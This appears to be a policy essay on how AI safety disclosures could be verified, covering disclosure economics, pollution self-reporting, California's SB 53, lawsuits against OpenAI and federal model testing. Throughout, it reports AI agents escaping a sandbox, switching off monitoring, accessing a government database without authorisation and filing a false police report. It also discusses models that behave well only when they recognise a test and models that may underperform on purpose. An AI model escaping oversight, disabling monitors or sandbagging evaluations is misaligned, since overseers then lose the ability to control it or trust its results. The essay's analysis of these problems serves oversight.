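In one economic theory, companies with good results force the others to disclose theirs. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* each presented a version in 1981. The earlier point about restaurants with an A grade comes from this theory.

Suppose five developers have models whose safeguards deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each developer knows only its own score. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model is average, a 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 gain by publishing, so they do. Customers then know that the others have a 1, 2 or 3 and assume a 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last developer has a 1.

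Customer pressure to disclose works only if customers notice when a developer doesn't publish a score, know that it has one, and assume the worst. Customers must also be able to believe the published scores, either because the scores can be verified or because the penalty for lying is high enough. If a developer with a low score could safely publish a high one, customers would learn nothing from high scores, and other developers would have no reason to respond to them.

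Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose information that a receiver needed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions correctly.

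AI customers get little of the feedback that receivers needed. A company may choose a new model once a year and never learn what a missing test result would have shown. On VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, an article on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". A fixed form does this by printing "not tested" beside the question. But a developer might run a test, dislike the result and still enter "not tested". The form should have separate answers for "we ran no test" and "we ran a test and are withholding the result", so that a developer hiding a bad result has to either admit to withholding it or lie.

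A developer's silence about accidents is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain a model, but that other developers' silence did not necessarily mean they had none. Google, for example, may not have known in July about Gemini's break-ins in May, in which case its silence was honest but still misleading.

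### Pollution figures from the polluters

The main American example of self-reported disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. More than 21,000 industrial sites report each year how much of certain chemicals they release into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. According to the news organisation ProPublica, few sites measure what leaves their chimneys, and many estimate it with standard formulas, most of them decades old. The EPA largely lets companies decide whether their estimates are reasonable.

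Total releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory fell by 30% between 2001 and 2010, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*. Supporters of the inventory argue that companies pollute less when they fear appearing on a front page. But a company can also lower its reported figure by changing its estimate.

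De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions companies reported with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. The companies reported large falls, but the monitors did not always show similar ones. The comparison alone is not conclusive, because monitors also pick up chemicals from other sources and their readings depend on the wind.

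Their other test looked at the first digits of the figures. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical follow a similar declining pattern, the companies' figures should too. The figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting accurate estimates. The test can flag a suspicious set of figures, but it can't identify who misreported or by how much.

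Some of the errors make companies look worse. Boeing's factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Boeing had mistakenly counted the chromium materials it bought, forgetting that most of them stayed on its aircraft or in its filters. ProPublica's reporter at first thought he had found an environmental disaster.

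The EPA does check some figures by calling the sites that report the largest changes or the largest releases, according to its *TRI Data Quality*. Its staff contacted the Portland factory, which told them the figures were accurate. Boeing corrected the figures only after the reporter asked about them. Oregon's regulators already had much lower figures, because they require each site to show its calculations, which they then check. An AI disclosure form that included the method and raw counts behind each score would at least let outsiders attempt the same check.

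ProPublica also tried to contact the 200 sites that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% found errors in their reports, many as simple as a number in the wrong place. That figure is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole inventory, because the reporters chose sites with alarming figures and so were likely to catch overstatements, which companies are much happier to correct than understatements.

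When the EPA penalises a company over the inventory, it is almost always for failing to report, because an estimate is very hard to prove wrong. Regulators would probably enforce an AI disclosure law the same way, penalising developers far more often for missing documents than for false ones.

Even so, experts told ProPublica that the inventory was the best data available, and the reporters used it to map more than a thousand places with dangerous air. Unverified figures can help people decide where to investigate, provided someone then checks the actual conditions there.

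### Penalties for false statements

California's SB 53 makes some lies about frontier models unlawful. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither prohibition covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

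The definition of catastrophic risk described earlier leaves out attacks that people direct, so a developer that lied about how much its model helps human hackers might not violate the first prohibition. The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* covers only large developers, so a start-up below the revenue threshold that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

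The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, but legislators reduced it in response to opponents' concerns.

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes. The original $10 million would have been a little over two hours of revenue.

A fine deters a lie if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds what the developer gains. Suppose the same developer skips a test, claims to have run it, and launches two weeks earlier as a result. If the new model adds 5% to revenue, those two weeks are worth $40 billion × 5% × 14/365, or about $77 million. With a one in ten chance of a single $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $100,000. Even if the state always caught the lie, it would have to prove 77 violations to cancel out the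 gain. The law sets the maximum fine per violation, so a court might count several false entries in one document separately, but the form has only 14 items.

The figures for the gain and the chance of being caught are invented. A developer proven to have lied would also lose some customers and perhaps its best researchers, and for a company selling to banks and governments, those losses could easily matter more than the fine.

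### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The disputed safeguards are meant to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

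OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

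The two sides also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped tests of autonomous work. As with the chimney estimates, an outsider would struggle to prove OpenAI's conclusion false, and the good-faith exception protects a developer that reached a wrong conclusion reasonably.

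But SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception applies only to statements. The case that OpenAI broke its framework is therefore stronger than the case that it lied. OpenAI's best defence is that it read the framework correctly, and it did publish that reading with the model for critics to see. But a company that can interpret its own rules on launch day has a lot of freedom to decide what it promised.

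The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or court ruling over the model appears to have followed by the end of November 2026.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. This is essentially an accusation of false disclosure, but the complaint's title page cites California's general unfair competition law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53.

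The older law offers the state broader remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted every user who saw a misleading promise as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million users. No court has ruled on the claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

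The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. KQED explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report even the break-in at Hugging Face. The law's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

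The state also subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state still does not know the full extent of the problem because, the state says, OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. If an attorney general with a subpoena has trouble getting this information, a reader with only a published document has much less chance.

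### Private lawsuits

SB 53 does not let private parties sue over violations, according to National Law Review. Advocacy groups have therefore turned to the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two others sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The incidents they list include one AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another's false report to the Philadelphia police. They are asking for a court order but no damages.

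The payroll firm in the earlier example would struggle to bring its own fraud claim if its managers never opened the disclosure document, because they could not have relied on it. A legislature could solve this by letting anyone harmed by a model sue over a false entry that contributed to the harm, even if they had not read it.

One practical advantage of private suits is that a court can order a developer to produce its internal test logs. But suits could also make the documents worse, because a developer that expects a lawsuit over every wrong number will have lawyers remove as many numbers as the form allows. Allowing suits only over entries that the developer knew were false would reduce this problem but make the claims harder to prove.

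### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer ran a hacking test, got a bad result and wrote "not tested". SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act about a violation of its disclosure rules or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

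The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, though contractors may do some of the testing. The protection probably also excludes an engineer who works on the app and happens to see the test result. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the remedies are limited to court orders and lawyers' fees, so someone who loses her job cannot win damages under SB 53 itself.

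California's labour code forbids employers to retaliate against any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of law. A ban on false statements therefore helps even if the fine is small. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that once lying about a safety framework is illegal, existing whistleblower protections apply to people who expose the lie. Without such a ban, a false system card might break only a company's promise, so an employee who revealed it might not be protected.

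Both routes mainly cover reports to officials or managers, and neither clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist. If an engineer reports a false entry on day 3 of a 14-day wait, someone in government must be ready to act on her report before day 14. Even without checking every document, the government would need an office that can investigate the few that insiders challenge.

### Rivals, victims and outside testers

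Competitors have the skills to test a released model and a commercial reason to embarrass its developer. If a developer reports that its model fails 95% of hacking tasks, a competitor can run the same tasks on launch day. But competitors may hesitate to challenge the developer publicly when their own documents have weak entries. They also cannot rerun a test on a version that was never released, or see how the developer's staff use the model.

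Victims sometimes learn of an attack first, as Hugging Face did in July. A victim with less skilled security staff might never have noticed it, and even one that notices an attack may be unable to tell which company's model was responsible.

Watchdog groups have limited money for checking these documents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, Encode and others who had supported SB 53, demanding private communications and information about the groups' funders. The groups called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its existing legal dispute with Elon Musk. Whatever the motive, a small group that has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena has less to spend on checking system cards.

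The table shows who could most easily discover different kinds of false entry.

| False entry | Who could find out | How |
|---|---|---|
| A safety score that is too good | Rivals, outside testers | Repeat the test after release |
| A safeguard that does not work | Outside testers, attackers | Try to get past it |
| "Not tested" in place of a bad result | Employees | Saw the result |
| An omitted accident | Victims, employees | Found traces of it or heard about it |
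| Understated internal use | Employees | Know how colleagues use the model |

Most entries that only employees can check describe events before release. Outsiders usually can't test the model until the waiting period is over, so they are better at exposing a false document than at stopping the release that depends on it.

### Auditors whom the company pays

A developer could hire an outside firm to confirm its document, but an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. The best test of how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

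Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, an audit firm may serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can ban auditors who report inaccurately. Even so, some auditors were probably making up their numbers. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which is less than it costs to take the readings.

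Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
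- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors.

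The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if the regulator learned the truth. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so their experiment cannot show whether random assignment or repeat measurement would have been enough alone. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

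AI developers have at least as much influence over their evaluators as the plants had over their auditors. A developer chooses who tests its model, decides how much access they get, and can choose someone else next time. An evaluator with only three possible clients has a strong reason not to offend any of them.

A legislature could copy Gujarat by paying evaluators from a levy on developers, assigning them at random and having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the tests. But someone would have to run the fund, decide which evaluators qualify and act on what they find. The Gujarat plants presumably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to use the more reliable reports, and AI developers would not have that reason to improve if there were no regulator. There may also be too few evaluators. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that an independent private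 market for checking developers does not yet exist and that government would have to do the work at first. SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

### Honest mistakes

A developer can sign a false document without lying. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If that is true, an OpenAI officer who signed a disclosure document the day after the attack could have left the attack out in good faith. The state argues that OpenAI should have noticed the earlier warning signs, so a court might still find the omission unreasonable.

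Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, quotes the model telling its testers that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved more often in some tests. Good results can therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the test.

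A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at its normal rate otherwise. Then:

Reported rate = normal rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks except when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, its developer will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of tests, or two failures in 1,000 instead of 20. If the next model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise no better, the rate falls to 0.1%. The developer will then report in the new document that misbehaviour has halved, and the figures will accurately record what the testers saw.

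Capability tests can fail in the same way. If a model deliberately did badly on a hacking test, its developer would sincerely report that the model is poor at hacking, and the hospital would lose its reason to patch early.

Heavier fines would not correct this kind of error, because the developer believes what it wrote. An employee would have nothing to report, and an honest auditor who repeated the test would probably get the same wrong answer. The developer can estimate how often the model recognises each test as a test, report that rate beside the score, and build tests from real tasks, which are harder for the model to distinguish from ordinary work.

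A developer can check its document by comparing the test results with the model's behaviour after release. A law could require the developer of a hosted model to do this from its usage records after, say, 60 days, and to amend the document if the two differ. Those records may be incomplete. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. The developer of a model with published weights would have few usage records and would have to rely on other people to report errors in its document.

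## What would a government check add, and what would it cost?

No official reviews the disclosure document under the federal franchise rule, but 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, require a franchisor to register before selling there. According to GAO, examiners in these states review the document and comment on it before the state approves the registration. Some other states require only a filing, and the rest require nothing. Although California examines franchise disclosure documents, nobody in its government has a duty to check a report on a frontier model.

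GAO describes the reviews in the 14 states but did not set out to measure whether they help franchise buyers. A simple comparison with buyers in other states would be hard to interpret. A chain that sells nationwide may correct its document for an examiner in Maryland and then use the same text in Texas, which has no such review. Buyers in both states would benefit, and the comparison would show no difference. Some states also restrict how a franchisor can end or change a contract, so a lower failure rate there might result from those restrictions rather than the reviews.

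The hard-to-read documents in Benoliel and Zheng's readability study, described earlier, came from Wisconsin, one of the 14 states. Registration there evidently did not enforce the federal requirement for plain English. This may be weak evidence about the other states, because the 14 include states that require registration without a review.

An examiner at a desk also cannot find some kinds of error, such as an estimate for a building that is far too low, though she can notice an incomplete fee table or two figures that disagree.

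### Reading the document or testing the model

An AI agency that only read disclosure documents would have the same problem, although it would be cheap to run. A handful of developers might file a few dozen documents a year, and one or two officials could check them for blank items, scores reported without a method, and answers that contradict the previous document. Journalists and software can already do most of this if the documents are public, so the officials' main advantage is that they could send a document back to the developer.

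Testing the model adds more, because outsiders usually can't do it before release. Suppose one document in ten contains a serious false entry, and government testers catch half of these documents. Out of 100 documents, they would catch five and miss five, and the missed ones would be among the 95 that pass. A hospital relying on a document that passed would be misled about 5% of the time instead of 10%. But the hospital might prepare less because it knows the government has checked, and then the five missed documents would do more damage.

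Government testers would catch false or missing information more often for some items in the disclosure document than for others. They could repeat a hacking test or try to get past a safeguard, as British and American government testers have already done. They would do worse with a model that recognises tests, since it could mislead them just as it could mislead its developer. Testing the model would not reveal an accident that the company left out or a bad result that it entered as "not tested", so officials would need the company's records to find those.

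### Who would check, and who could block a release

The federal government has chosen to test models only if developers agree. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), agencies must create a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered". The 30 days of voluntary access described earlier apply only to covered models, which then go to trusted partners before their public release.

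The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

Trump had been due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The article adds that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them. Tom's Hardware reports that the postponed draft included the 90-day period. The signed order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

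Some members of Congress want the review to be mandatory. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put the Department of Energy in charge of mandatory reviews.

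The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let the government block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model beyond human control.

| Scheme | Who checks | Timing | Can anyone block a release? |
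|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise registration in 14 states | State examiners | Before sales begin | Yes, the state |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, voluntary | Not under the order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus up to 30 more | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Independent evaluators | Routine reviews | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
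| Illinois' frontier AI law | Outside auditors | No wait before release | No |
| Unverified disclosure with a wait | Nobody | 14 days | No |

Other proposals differ mainly on who should do the checking. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the private market is not ready, so it would start with the government. After Trump signed the order, the group's president, Brad Carson, called on Congress to make the order's protections mandatory.

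Gottheimer also doubts that private evaluators could replace the government. He says they can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances. A standards body would have the same difficulty with tests that depend on classified information, but it could maintain the public list of tests that a disclosure form needs.

Illinois' outside audits and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September both avoid the need for a large public agency. On 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But auditors whom the companies choose and pay have a reason to please them, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did before the experiment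 there.

### The executive order since August

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the rules for early access. An official told CBS News that they finished on time (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But on 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

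Later that month, the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for the framework to be published, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

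On 12 November, members of Trump's AI task force were still discussing pre-release tests under the order, which remain voluntary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Shorouk News' *US recommendation for AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents* (2026). But while the rules are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the government applies them evenly or whether a worrying model fell outside them.

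Participation may also be less voluntary than it sounds. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other developers' models. That risk might persuade a company that sells to the Pentagon to take part, but it gives a company with only private customers much less reason to do so. The Next Web points out that a developer racing to ship a product can opt out.

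### An agency with $10 million a year

CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release for national security risks, including cyber and biological ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public results or cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

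The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). If it spent all of that on 20 releases a year, it would have $500,000 for each.

Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more a year. A developer with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much within 16 hours, so a levy on developers could easily pay for it. Money is therefore probably the easiest shortage to fix. The executive order did not fix it, because it relies on existing appropriations and does not specify what resources the benchmarking will get.

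CAISI also lacks a permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director as well. The office has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

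Better funding would not supply a reliable testing method either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, and a tester who checks only the final booking would miss it. Reading every step takes much longer, and a serious test would include thousands of tasks.

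Capacity matters more if the law sets a deadline. Suppose the NSA has three teams, each review takes a team 30 days, and five developers submit models in the same week. Two of the models have to wait a month for a team. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish the review in time, so with a 30-day deadline, those two could be released unchecked. An extension would give the teams time to review them, but the total delay would then be 60 days, longer than a leading model usually stays ahead.

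That deadline protects developers from an open-ended wait, like the one for new chemicals. But if the agency had too few staff to finish reviews in time, the deadline would turn a mandatory review into just a waiting period. That could be worse for the public than the disclosure scheme, because the developer would have given its information to the NSA instead of posting it on a website.

According to The Next Web, AI companies also object that mandatory testing would slow American innovation, help Chinese competitors that face no equivalent rule, and set a precedent for government control over releases. Only the third objection is specific to a government check. The first two apply to any compulsory delay, including a 14-day wait, and are stronger when the review is longer.

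### Secrecy and political discretion

The fear of government control over releases has a basis in recent events. The order disclaims any power to license models, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the administration regularly blocks releases without giving its criteria, developers already face something like licensing, but without published standards or a way to appeal.

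An official with discretion can respond to a danger that no legislature foresaw, which will sometimes be necessary. But she can also favour a company because its chief executive gets on with the president. Outsiders cannot tell which she has done if they see neither the test results nor her reasons.

Federal policy has also changed quickly. In October, the task force declared that AI companies must report and fix security incidents, but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). At the November meeting, officials instead urged agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months, to encourage reporting. Either policy might be sensible, but a developer deciding whether to admit an accident would have had to guess which would apply.

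CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a bigger budget would do little for the public if CAISI's results stayed private.

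The office has stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes general advice, such as the ten voluntary practices it helped write in October for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, 2026). This advice is useful to developers, but a hospital cannot use it to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

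Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which techniques worry the government most. The Congressional Research Service also warns that foreign spies or criminals might target the sensitive details that agencies collect. These are reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret, but they don't justify the White House hiding who does the testing, how a developer can dispute a decision, or what happens after day 30.

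A government check can be public, as it is in car safety. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data and set national standards. Carmakers know the rules in advance, and buyers can look up the results.

The dispute with Anthropic creates a more basic problem, because government testers need access to the models. In June, parts of the NSA, the agency that decides which models the order covers, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). A voluntary scheme works badly when the government and a leading developer are fighting about something else, and a compulsory one would need a court that could order access quickly.

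Anthropic's draft bill limits political discretion by sending the decision to a judge. The government would have to present evidence that the model met a written standard, and the developer could reply. The drawback is that "imminent" harm to more than 50 people is difficult to prove before a model has done anything. Anthropic would be subject to this standard, so it has an interest in setting it high, but it would also benefit from a rule that stops a reckless competitor.

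### Who benefits from a review

Large companies can handle government reviews more easily than start-ups can. Levi and colleagues advise developers to assess their own models' hacking abilities, prepare staff who can work with classified evaluations, and plan for a delay of up to 30 days. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to this work, but a start-up may have to take engineers off model development.

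The main point of Stan's article is that secrecy adds to the advantage. A company that has seen the framework can schedule its tests and launch around it, while a smaller competitor learns what the government wants only when the government asks for early access. Open-source developers especially need to know the rules beforehand, because they cannot recall a model after releasing it.

A disclosure form also costs a small company proportionately more, as Perault argues, but everyone can read it in advance. The same 14 items and 14 days would apply to a start-up and to Google, and no official could quietly give one of them an easier version.

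### What an unverified document keeps

An unverified document doesn't depend on an evaluator. The developer would still have to file and wait if CAISI lost another director or Congress cut its budget, and the public would still learn what Anthropic said about its next model even if the company had a dispute with the NSA. The agency's only routine job is to record a date, so a hostile administration would have little to neglect or misuse.

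The public can also read the disclosure document. Under the executive order, a hospital that is not a trusted partner may learn nothing from a 30-day government test. The order does create a clearinghouse for sharing software vulnerabilities and distributing patches, with help for rural hospitals and community banks. If the clearinghouse works, it could protect a small hospital better than any disclosure document, but the hospital would have to trust that somebody was using the testers' findings. The hospital could check a public document itself, and so could a researcher who suspects that the government has overlooked something.

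These advantages do not guarantee that a disclosure document is accurate, and a government test could catch some errors that nobody else would find before release. The test could take place during the waiting period, although two weeks would be tight for testers who now get up to 30 days. Anthropic's draft bill already combines published findings with outside reviews.

A public document could also include basic facts about the secret reviews. If the law counted government agencies as outside evaluators under item 10 of the specimen form, each developer would have to report whether the NSA or CAISI had tested its model and for how many days. The form could also require the developer to say whether the agency recommended changes and whether it made all of them, without describing any weakness. Readers could then see which models the government never tested, and whether it spent three days testing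 one company's model and the full 30 on another's.
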